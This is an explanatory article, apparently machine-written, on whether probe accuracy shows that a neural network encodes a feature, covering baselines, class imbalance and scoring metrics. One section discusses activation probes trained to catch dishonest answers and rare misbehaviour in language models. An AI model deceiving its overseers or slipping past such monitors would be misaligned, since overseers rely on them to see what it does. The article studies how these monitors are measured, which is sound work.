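# Whether Probe Accuracy Shows That a Representation Encodes a Feature

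## What a probe is and what "encodes" can mean

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Probing is among the most common methods in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and researchers have applied it to language models, image classifiers, robot controllers and models of gene activity. If a probe predicts the property well on examples it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" or "represents" the property. But a high score can have several causes, and some of them have little to do with anything the network learned.

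A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations. Together they form a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A language model computes one such vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some older networks represent a whole sentence as a single vector.

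A network trained to translate English into French may turn each English sentence into one vector along the way. Even if the network was never trained to identify tense, it might be possible to find the tense of the sentence's main verb in that vector. The main verb is in the past tense in "She smiled when the train arrived", but in the present in "He says she left and took the car", although the other two verbs there are past. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, tested a range of sentence encoders for this property and nine others related to length, word order and grammar.

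### Training a probe

The researcher first freezes the network's weights so that the measurement cannot change them, then runs many sentences through the network and stores each vector with the correct label, "past" or "present". Each sentence needs to go through the network only once, which saves time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images a second through one network but read stored activations from disk at 6,000 a second.

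Conneau and colleagues split their data into 100,000 sentences to train each probe, 10,000 to choose its settings and 10,000 to test it, with equal numbers of past and present sentences in each set. No main-verb form appeared as a main verb in more than one set. If "smiled" was a main verb in training, it was not one in the test, so the probe could not succeed by looking up a verb form from its training data. The labels came from an automatic parser, which had the tense right in 85% of the 200 test sentences that one of the researchers checked by hand.

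Then the researcher fits the classifier. Write h for the representation. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights with one row per label, and b holds one constant per label. Each row of W produces a weighted sum of the activations, which serves as a score for its label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. With two labels all this comes down to one weighted sum and a threshold. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat surface with the past-tense sentences on one side and the present-tense sentences on the other, and if a surface exists that sorts them without error, the two classes are linearly separable.

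A probe with one hidden layer computes

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces every negative number with zero. (The constants are left out here for brevity.) The extra step lets the probe bend its boundary. If past-tense sentences were exactly those in which two particular activations had opposite signs, no single weighted sum could sort them, but a probe with a hidden layer could. The same flexibility makes its successes harder to interpret, since a powerful enough probe may work the property out for itself. Accuracy alone often fails to tell the two kinds apart. On one standard task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured 97.2% for a linear probe and 97.3% for one with a hidden layer, though the second could memorise arbitrary labels far better.

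Last, the researcher scores the probe on the test sentences. The score is usually accuracy for labels (the share the probe gets right) and R² for quantities (the share of their variation that the predictions account for).

### The first use: linear separability

Probing is slightly older than the term "probe". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors, followed by a 2016 study of grammar inside a translation network. In the same period, Alain and Bengio introduced the term for the linear classifiers they used on image networks, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They set out to measure only linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary could sort the images at each layer into the classes the network was learning to recognize.

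In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with a nearly unbroken fall in between. The deeper layers don't contain more information about the class. A layer computes its output only from its input, so it can lose information about the picture but never gain any (the formal statement is the data processing inequality). Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of raw file bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the picture. Similarly, deeper layers make information about the class easier to use, and a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use it.

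They also used probes to find faults. In a deliberately absurd 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, they found that the bypassed half carried no useful signal even though the network as a whole was learning.

Alain and Bengio's probes predict the same labels as the network's last layer, which is itself a linear classifier, so a probe halfway up measures progress towards something the network certainly does. Later work gave up this advantage. Alain and Bengio noted that the labels could be anything, and language researchers went on to probe for tense, parts of speech and sentence structure, none of which a translation network ever has to output. Researchers also drew broader conclusions from good scores. Belinkov found that they took them as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", and sometimes of how the network performs its task, often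 without defining the terms.

### What a good score can come from

Probes on one type of encoder trained for translation got the tense right in 89.5% to 90.5% of test sentences, depending on the target language. Conneau and colleagues take such a success to mean that the encoder "is storing readable tense information". A high score has at least four rival explanations.

A probe may score well by always guessing the most common label, for example if nine sentences in ten are in the past tense. It may also rely on surface cues in the input, such as other verbs that share the main verb's tense, which the network's architecture may pass along even when its weights are random. Or the probe may learn the task from the labelled examples, for instance by memorising which words go with which label.

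Equal class sizes deal with the first of these, and separate sets of main verbs reduce the fourth. For the other two, Conneau and colleagues' own comparisons are revealing:

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy on tense (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same guess) | 50.0 |
| Length of the sentence | 56.5 |
| Weighted word counts | 77.7 |
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | 89.1 |
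| Vector from the encoder with random weights | 89.2 |
| Vector from the encoder trained to translate | 89.5 to 90.5 |

The word vectors in the fourth row are ready-made lists of numbers, one per word, that place similar words close together. Averaging them discards word order, and with it any direct sign of which verb is the main one. That hardly matters here, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence. Sentences like "She smiled when the train arrived" are much more common than ones like "He says she left and took the car," where the main verb is in the present tense and the other two are in the past.

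Training the encoder on translation raised scores by 0.3 to 1.3 points over leaving its weights random. With 10,000 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the upper end of that gain is probably real, but the lower end could be luck. A convolutional encoder gained about ten points or more from training (from 78.2% to between 87.9% and 90.4%), but this only brought it roughly level with the averaged word vectors.

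### Three claims in one word

Does the trained encoder encode tense, then? It depends on which of three claims the word is making.

The weakest claim is that a probe can predict the feature from the activations. This is clearly true for tense, since 90% accuracy is far above 50%. It would be true even if the prediction relied entirely on the other verbs in the sentence, because the claim is only about what can be extracted from the vector, not how it got there. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) collects concepts of representation from neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. This claim is close to the broadest of them, under which a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

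Even this claim needs to specify the kind of probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Probing would have little point if it measured information in that strict sense. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, respond with the example of an encrypted document, which has the same information about its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key. It is therefore more informative to say that a linear probe can predict tense from a layer than to say that the layer contains information about tense, which is nearly always true.

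A stronger claim is that the activations contain information about the feature beyond what simple facts about the input reveal. For tense, the obvious simple fact is which words the sentence contains, and the encoder's 90% is only a point or so above the score those words alone can achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score achievable from such simple facts the floor, and proposes comparing every probe score with it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to outperform both always guessing the most common label and a classifier that sees only the prompt text before it counts as evidence of information inside the model.

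An encoder may add more than a small margin over the floor suggests, though. Suppose a vector recorded the tense correctly only in the 4.8% of sentences where the main verb doesn't match the rest, and was blank otherwise. A probe on it would score about 52%, far below the word vectors, but the vector would hold the information they lack. Hewitt and colleagues make this argument about parts of speech. Subtracting one score from another is therefore only a first approximation to what a representation adds.

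A robot study shows how much the first two claims can differ. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a robot controller, which takes camera images and a written instruction, to predict how much of the task remained. The probe reached an R² of 0.95. They then kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple there. The probe's output barely changed, though a robot halfway through moving a pear has made no progress with an apple. The probe had probably found a correlate of progress in the images and ignored the instruction. A second probe, trained at a later layer on examples with swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33, partly because the labels for the swapped examples were rough guesses.

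The third claim is that the network uses the feature to produce its output. A probe score alone cannot establish this, because the probe is a separate classifier that the network does not use. Testing the claim requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. When Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the activations along the first probe's direction, toward more progress, the robot's actions did not become those of a later stage in the task.

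In language models, the gap can be visible in the answers themselves. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had six open-weight models and their further-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Classifiers given only short sequences of words also separated the texts well, so the second claim is in some doubt here too.

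Researchers disagree about which of these claims "encodes" should refer to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept "the property is encoded" as a fair conclusion from a probe, but not "the model uses it". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter. In their example, a successful probe for refusal justifies saying that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria are summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also holds that a system must use information in order to represent it. This dispute is largely about vocabulary, and it does little harm as long as authors say which claim they mean.

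However, the claim that a network uses a feature does not guarantee that the other two are both true. A translation network could choose the tense of the main French verb by a simple vote among the verbs in the source sentence. It would be using a tense signal that adds nothing to a list of the words, and it would do well on nearly every sentence in the test. But it would put the main verb of "He says she left and took the car" in the past, because two of the three verbs are in the past tense.

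## How unequal class sizes distort accuracy and other scores

Conneau and colleagues tested their tense probe on equal numbers of past and present sentences, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Most features divide less evenly. Few emails are spam, most squares on a game board may be empty, and a language model may give thousands of honest answers for each dishonest one. With such class imbalance, a classifier can score highly by always guessing the most common label. This score is called the majority baseline.

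The problem is old and well known, but researchers still often report accuracy alone. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that accuracy was the most common score. Of the datasets with an accuracy score, 83% had no other kind of score.

### Two probes and a constant guess

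Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and the feature is present in 50 of them (the positives) and absent in 950 (the negatives). Answering "no" every time gives 95% accuracy. Two probes do the following:

| | Positives found (TP) | Positives missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Negatives right (TN) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% |
| Probe A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 940 | 96% |
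| Probe B | 45 | 5 | 75 | 875 | 92% |

The four counts make up the confusion matrix. Their usual names are true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

Probe B finds 45 of the 50 positives and probe A finds only 20, yet A has excellent accuracy and B scores below a constant guess of "negative". Compared with that guess, B gets 45 more positives right but 75 more negatives wrong, a net loss of 30 cases.

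If both probes kept their success rates on each class but the classes were equal in size, A would be 69% accurate and B 91%. Imbalance therefore adds about 26 points to A's accuracy. It hardly changes B's accuracy but raises the baseline from 50% to 95%, so B's accuracy falls below the baseline and no longer shows the probe's success.

Something similar happens in published results. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) pools studies of classifiers that try to tell lies from truths. The predicted accuracy was 77.0% where the larger class made up 60% of the cases and 83.6% where it made up 90%. Relative to the majority baseline, though, accuracy fell from 17 points above to about 6 points below, so the higher raw figure doesn't mean the unbalanced datasets were easier. The classifiers below the baseline may still have learned something, as B did, but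 their accuracy can't show it.

Some researchers use a more lenient baseline. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) considers guessing classes at random in proportion to how often they occur. The expected accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% in the example. B scores above this baseline but below the majority baseline. No method that ignores the input has a higher expected accuracy than the majority baseline, so the majority baseline is the better one to report.

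### Scores from the four counts

Several other scores combine the same counts in different ways:

| Score | Formula | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 92.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 5% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 50% | 69.5% | 91.1% |
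| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 for each class | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

(For a constant guess the last formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers set to 0 by convention.)

Recall is the share of positives that the probe finds. It doesn't count false alarms, so a probe that answers "yes" every time has 100% recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and it doesn't count misses. A probe that flagged only one case, correctly, and missed the other 49 positives would have 100% precision.

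Balanced accuracy gives each class half the weight, so always guessing the same class scores 50%. It separates A from B most clearly. However, it doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, so B scores 91% even though five in eight of its positive predictions are wrong.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It leaves out true negatives, so its value depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If "feature absent" were the positive class, A's F1 would be 0.98 instead of 0.50. For the same reason, F1 can be high for an uninformative classifier when the positive class is common. If 90% of examples are positive, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95.

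Macro F1 avoids this choice by computing F1 for each class and averaging the results. But Blagec and colleagues point out that the name is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. B scores 0.74 on the first formula and 0.78 on the second, so anyone reporting macro F1 needs to say which one they used.

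The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the probe's answers and the true labels, and ranges from −1 to 1. Advocates such as Chicco and Jurman consider it one of the most informative scores for unbalanced data. It uses all four counts, treats the two classes symmetrically, and comes close to 1 only when recall, specificity, and the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right are all high. B has high recall and specificity, and over 99% of its "no" answers are right, but its low precision reduces its MCC to 0.55.

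Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, objects that precision isn't a property of the classifier alone, because it also depends on how common the positives are. Writing π for their share of the cases,

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

If B's recall and specificity stay fixed and only π changes, its scores become:

| Positives | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
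|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.9% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 95% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 37.5% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 99% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 10.3% | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The probe and the representation are the same in all these rows, so the fall in MCC from 0.82 to 0.29 would mislead someone who wants to know whether the activations separate the two classes. The fall does matter to anyone who plans to use B as an alarm, because at 1% positives about nine in ten alarms would be false. The advocates of MCC and their critics are partly answering different questions, and Li's objection is more relevant to most probing studies.

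### Scores that don't need a threshold

All the scores so far depend on a threshold. A probe usually outputs a probability, and the researcher counts anything above 50% as a "yes". A probe might give every positive a probability of 40% and every negative 10%. At the usual threshold, it classifies every case as "no" and only matches the majority baseline, but a threshold of 25% would classify every case correctly.

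AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this dependence. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. The imaginary probe has an AUROC of 1, and a constant guess has 0.5 whatever the class sizes.

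AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect probabilities that are all too high or all too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a user would face.

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Researchers usually approximate it by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive, going down the ranking from the highest score. True negatives don't directly affect it, and, as with AUROC, only the order of the scores matters. A constant guess scores the share of positives, which is 0.05 in the example. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri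 and Aouada, 2026) describes a case at the other extreme, an image test in which 90% of the pictures count as anomalies, so an AUPRC of 0.90 is no better than chance.

Because this baseline changes with the class sizes, two results from one paper can be hard to compare. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe to find errors in a model's medical reasoning. Errors make up 36.4% of one test set and 22.1% of the other, so chance is 0.36 on the first and 0.22 on the second. The paper also reports AUROC, for which chance is 0.5 on both.

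Log loss scores the probabilities themselves. If y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p is the probe's probability that the case is positive, then

log loss = −average of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower log loss is better, and a classifier gets the lowest expected log loss by giving the true probabilities, a property that Van Calster and colleagues call strict properness. The best constant guess is the share of positives, and its log loss is 0.693 for equal classes but only 0.199 when 5% of the cases are positive. A probe with a log loss of 0.19 on the example would therefore be only slightly better than the constant guess. Dividing the probe's log loss by that of the constant guess and subtracting the result from 1 gives a more readable figure, McFadden's R², which is zero for the constant guess. A poor log loss can mean either that the probe ranks the cases badly or that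 it ranks them well but gives overconfident probabilities.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies when an AI assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the points in its data, so an assistant that always stayed silent would be about 87% accurate. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict the decision of a language model, Qwen3-8B, from its activations before and after it wrote out its reasoning. They chose AUROC because a probe's accuracy can understate the information in the activations, since the majority baseline is already so high and the threshold may be in the wrong place.

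The probes had an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.976. So the decision becomes readable from the activations while the model reasons, although by the end the activations may partly reflect the text the model has just written. Mendi and Bent don't report the corresponding accuracies, so the size of the understatement is unknown.

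AUROC can also vary widely by chance when positives are very few, so a score reported without an interval is then of little use. Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions 100 times at each level of imbalance. The average stayed at 0.5, but at the most extreme imbalances a single run could reach about 0.75. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports a language-model probe with an AUROC of 0.57 and a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79. In its most unbalanced tests, some of the random resamples used to compute such intervals contained only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined.

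### The dispute over AUPRC and AUROC

Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC for unbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites work from 2015 for the usual reason, which is that a large improvement on the rare class may barely change AUROC. Suppose one case in a thousand is positive, and a classifier finds every positive with a false positive rate of 1%. About 9% of the cases it flags are positive. If a better classifier also finds every positive but cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, about half of the cases it flags are positive. Yet if each positive scores higher than 99% of negatives with the first classifier and 99.9% with the second, AUROC rises only from 0.990 to 0.999.

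McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this doesn't make AUPRC the better score in general. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the share of negatives that score higher, and F(t) the share of all cases that score higher. They prove that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

where E is the average over the positives. Apart from the fixed factor (1 − π), the only difference is the division by F(t). Near the top of the ranking F(t) is small, so false positives there count for much more.

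For example, suppose a test set has 50 positives and 950 negatives. If a negative is ranked first and a positive second, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.01 to the average precision. If a negative is ranked 99th and the 40th positive is ranked 100th, swapping them raises the precision at that positive from 40/100 to 40/99, which adds only 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount, because each corrects the order of one of the 47,500 pairs of a positive and a negative.

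On this account, the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter. AUPRC suits a drug search in which a laboratory can test only the top few candidates, because false positives are expensive. In early cancer screening, the worst errors are low scores for patients who have cancer, and AUPRC gives those errors the least weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for screening and for comparing models with no particular use in mind. Most probing studies fall into that last group.

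They also show that, under certain conditions, improving AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. In their simulations, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking mostly in the first group. The effect was milder on real data and clearest where the groups differed most. A researcher who picked a probe's layer by AUPRC on a test set that mixed several topics might choose the layer that works best on the topics where the feature is common.

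The belief in AUPRC seems to have spread largely by repetition. In a search of over 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC for medical models. They see no reason to call it misleading when positives are rare, and they object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and ignores true negatives. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), however, drops AUROC because it averages over false positive rates that no user would accept. It instead reports average precision, along with recall at fixed false positive rates such as 1%.

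Neither AUROC nor AUPRC captures every difference in performance. In *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026), training methods that differed in balanced accuracy had similar AUROC and AUPRC. The paper takes this as evidence that these two metrics are less informative. Alternatively, the methods may have ranked the cases about equally well and differed mainly in where their thresholds fell.

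### What a probe learns from random vectors

A probe can learn the class sizes even if the representation contains no information about the label. With two labels, a linear probe's formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. If the representation h is pure noise, no weights w help on new cases, and with plenty of training data w ends up near zero. But the constant b doesn't multiply anything in h, so training can still adjust it to the class sizes. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, b settles near ln(50/950) = −2.94, which gives every case about a 5% probability of being positive, so the probe answers "no" every time and is 95% accurate.

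Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, use two baselines: the same probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only the class sizes, and random answers, which don't reflect even those. Their accuracies could differ widely. In the example, the probe would score 95% and coin flips 50%. (Shuffling the training labels also leaves the class sizes intact.) Klubička and Kelleher used AUROC, which doesn't depend on class sizes, so both baselines scored about 0.5 on all ten of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. On the tense task, a probe on averaged GloVe vectors (a standard set of word vectors) reached 0.863.

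An exact baseline also makes small scores meaningful. Klubička and Kelleher tested whether a vector's length carries information apart from its direction by replacing each GloVe sentence vector with a random one of the same length. They trained every probe 50 times and averaged the results. The probe for the number of words in the sentence scored 0.548. The random-vector baseline was 0.500 and the margin of error was about 0.001, so the vector's length does carry a little information about the number of words. The probe for tense scored 0.501, no better than chance.

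### Reweighting and resampling the training data

Researchers often try to fix imbalance by changing how they train the probe. They can give errors on the rare class more weight, duplicate its examples (oversampling), discard examples of the common class (undersampling), or create artificial rare-class examples between existing ones (SMOTE). For a linear probe, these methods usually affect the bias term b most.

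By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with representation h is positive are

odds = [density of h among positives / density of h among negatives] × [share of positives / share of negatives]

In the example, the second bracket is 1/19. Giving each positive 19 times the weight changes it to 1 and leaves the first bracket unchanged. This raises the log of the odds by ln 19 = 2.94 for every case. With ample data and a probe of the right form, training therefore adds 2.94 to b and leaves w unchanged. The new probe with a 50% threshold gives the same answers as the old one with a 5% threshold. It finds more positives and raises more false alarms than the old probe did at 50%, but it ranks the cases in the same order.

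Large tests mostly support this. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) balanced the training data for ten medical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients. AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The predicted risks also became less accurate, as expected when models train on data in which illness is artificially common.

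The theory also explains why studies of these methods disagree about which is best. A method that moves the threshold will look good on scores that improve with that move. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (Wainer and Franceschinell, 2018) compared several methods on 82 datasets. Doing nothing or reweighting worked best for AUROC and accuracy, and SMOTE worked best for F1 and MCC. For balanced accuracy, the best method was an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on a balanced sample.

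Mendi and Bent saw the same thing when they fine-tuned the language model itself. As they raised the share of "speak" examples in training from 13% to 50%, macro F1 fell from 0.455 to 0.357. AUROC after training on the 50% mixture was 0.66, about the same as the original model's 0.637. They attribute the fall in macro F1 to the mismatch between training and test data. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the 13% mixture, which matched the test data, had already lowered macro F1 by 0.08 from the original model's 0.536.

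The argument about b assumes plenty of data, but probes often have only about as many training examples as dimensions. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers under this condition. Imbalance still affected b the most and had fairly little effect on AUROC. But a mixture of undersampling and oversampling gave better results than plain reweighting.

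Discarding data can make predicted probabilities much less accurate when positives are few. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested undersampling on a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, which left only about 50 cases to train on. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Reweighting keeps every case, and across all five of Liu's datasets it raised the gap only from 0.052 to 0.058.

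Reweighting can also help reveal a signal that an ordinary classifier misses. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that identify cell types from gene activity. For one rare type with three training examples, the classifier built on the Geneformer model had an F1 of 0.000 with every training method the researchers tried. A class-balanced linear probe on the same model's representations reached 0.175. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe was trained and tested on different parts of the test set, while the classifier had only the three training examples. Still, the result shows that an F1 of zero doesn't necessarily mean the representation lacks the information.

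### Probes trained on a handful of positives

A probe meant to catch rare misbehaviour in a language model may have thousands of harmless training examples and only a few harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether it is better to use all the harmless examples or only as many as there are harmful ones. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty, and the linear probes used a weighted loss to compensate for the imbalance. Each test set was half positive, and they repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data.

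Training on all the negatives helped when positives were scarce. The table gives the average gain over balanced training for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Task | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
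| Dishonesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Extra negatives improve AUROC, even if imbalance mainly shifts b, because three positives and three negatives give a probe almost no data from which to learn w. Hundreds more negatives probably help it learn which differences between texts are unrelated to the feature.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had another language model write extra positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on the spam task, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, perhaps because the probes began to detect the style of the artificial text.

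The gains were less consistent on unfamiliar data. When the researchers tried the email probes on text messages, training on unbalanced data with 1 to 10 positive examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. Spam is also an easy concept for a large language model, and detecting subtler misbehaviour may require more examples.

A test set that is half positive works well for these two scores, since neither depends on the class sizes. But precision measured on such a set can be far from the precision in real use. If one answer in 10,000 were dishonest, a probe that caught every dishonest answer but had a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms for each one it caught.

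## Guessing from label frequencies in boards, plans and sentences

Spam and dishonest answers are rare because of how people and models behave. In other data, the imbalance comes from the structure of the task. A chessboard has 64 squares and at most 32 pieces, so at least half the squares are empty in every position. A planner usually has a few valid next actions and many invalid ones. Most objects in a story stay where they were, and most English words nearly always play the same grammatical role.

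Researchers like to probe data on boards, plans and sentences because the correct labels are easy to get. For example, a program can replay a chess game and list what is on each square after each move. But a probe can score well by learning where and when each label usually occurs, and the majority baseline is too crude to reveal this.

### Coarse and fine guesses

A frequency baseline gives the most common label within some group of cases, without using the representation. The groups can be larger or smaller:

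| Baseline | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One guess for everything | max P(y) |
| One guess per position | Σ P(s) max P(y given s) |
| One guess per position and time step | Σ P(s, t) max P(y given s, t) |
| One guess per word type | Σ P(w) max P(y given w) |

Here y is the label, s the position (such as a square on a board), t the time step and w the word. Each maximum is over the labels, and each sum is over the groups.

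At the start of a chess game, guessing "empty" for every square is right on 32 of the 64 squares, or 50%. Guessing each square's usual starting contents is right on all 64, because every game starts from the same position. An ordinary move changes two squares, so after each side has moved once, the starting position still matches the board on 60 squares (94%). It matches fewer squares as the game goes on. A baseline with a separate guess for each square at each turn can switch to "empty" on squares that pieces have usually left by then.

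Using smaller groups never lowers the baseline's score on the data used to count the frequencies, since each group's most common label is right at least as often there as the larger group's guess. It can lower the score on new data, because the most common label in a small group may be due to chance. Few chess games last 90 turns, for example, so the most common piece on a square at turn 90 may depend on just three or four games. The researcher should therefore count frequencies on the probe's training set, score the guesses on its test set, and use the guess from a larger group where a group has too few examples. A word that never occurred in training, for instance, can get the most common label overall.

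The groups should not be so fine that each holds a single complete input, because the baseline could then look up the correct label for every input. A reasonable minimum is to give the baseline any information that the probe can get with little or no computation by the model. If each square has its own probe, that probe can learn the square's label frequencies, so it should at least beat a baseline that always guesses the square's most common label. Language models also receive each token's position in the text as an input, so the turn number takes almost no computation to work out. For grammar probes, the readily available information is usually the word itself. Conneau and colleagues removed most of the advantage of knowing the word from their tense task by using different main-verb forms in training and testing.

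### Where a Sokoban agent will go

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a neural network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes plans ahead, even though it has no built-in simulator of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction of the agent's next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. If either event won't happen in the rest of the episode, its label is "never".

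About 80% of squares are labelled "never" for steps and about 90% for pushes, going by the precision and recall figures in the paper. Always guessing "never" would therefore be that accurate, so Bush and colleagues used macro F1, on which this guess scores only 0.18 for steps and 0.19 for pushes.

They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Some probes received only the square in question, and others received the three-by-three patch around it. Averaging the paper's scores for the five labels gives these macro F1 values:

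| Input to the probe | Steps, one square | Steps, 3×3 | Pushes, one square | Pushes, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

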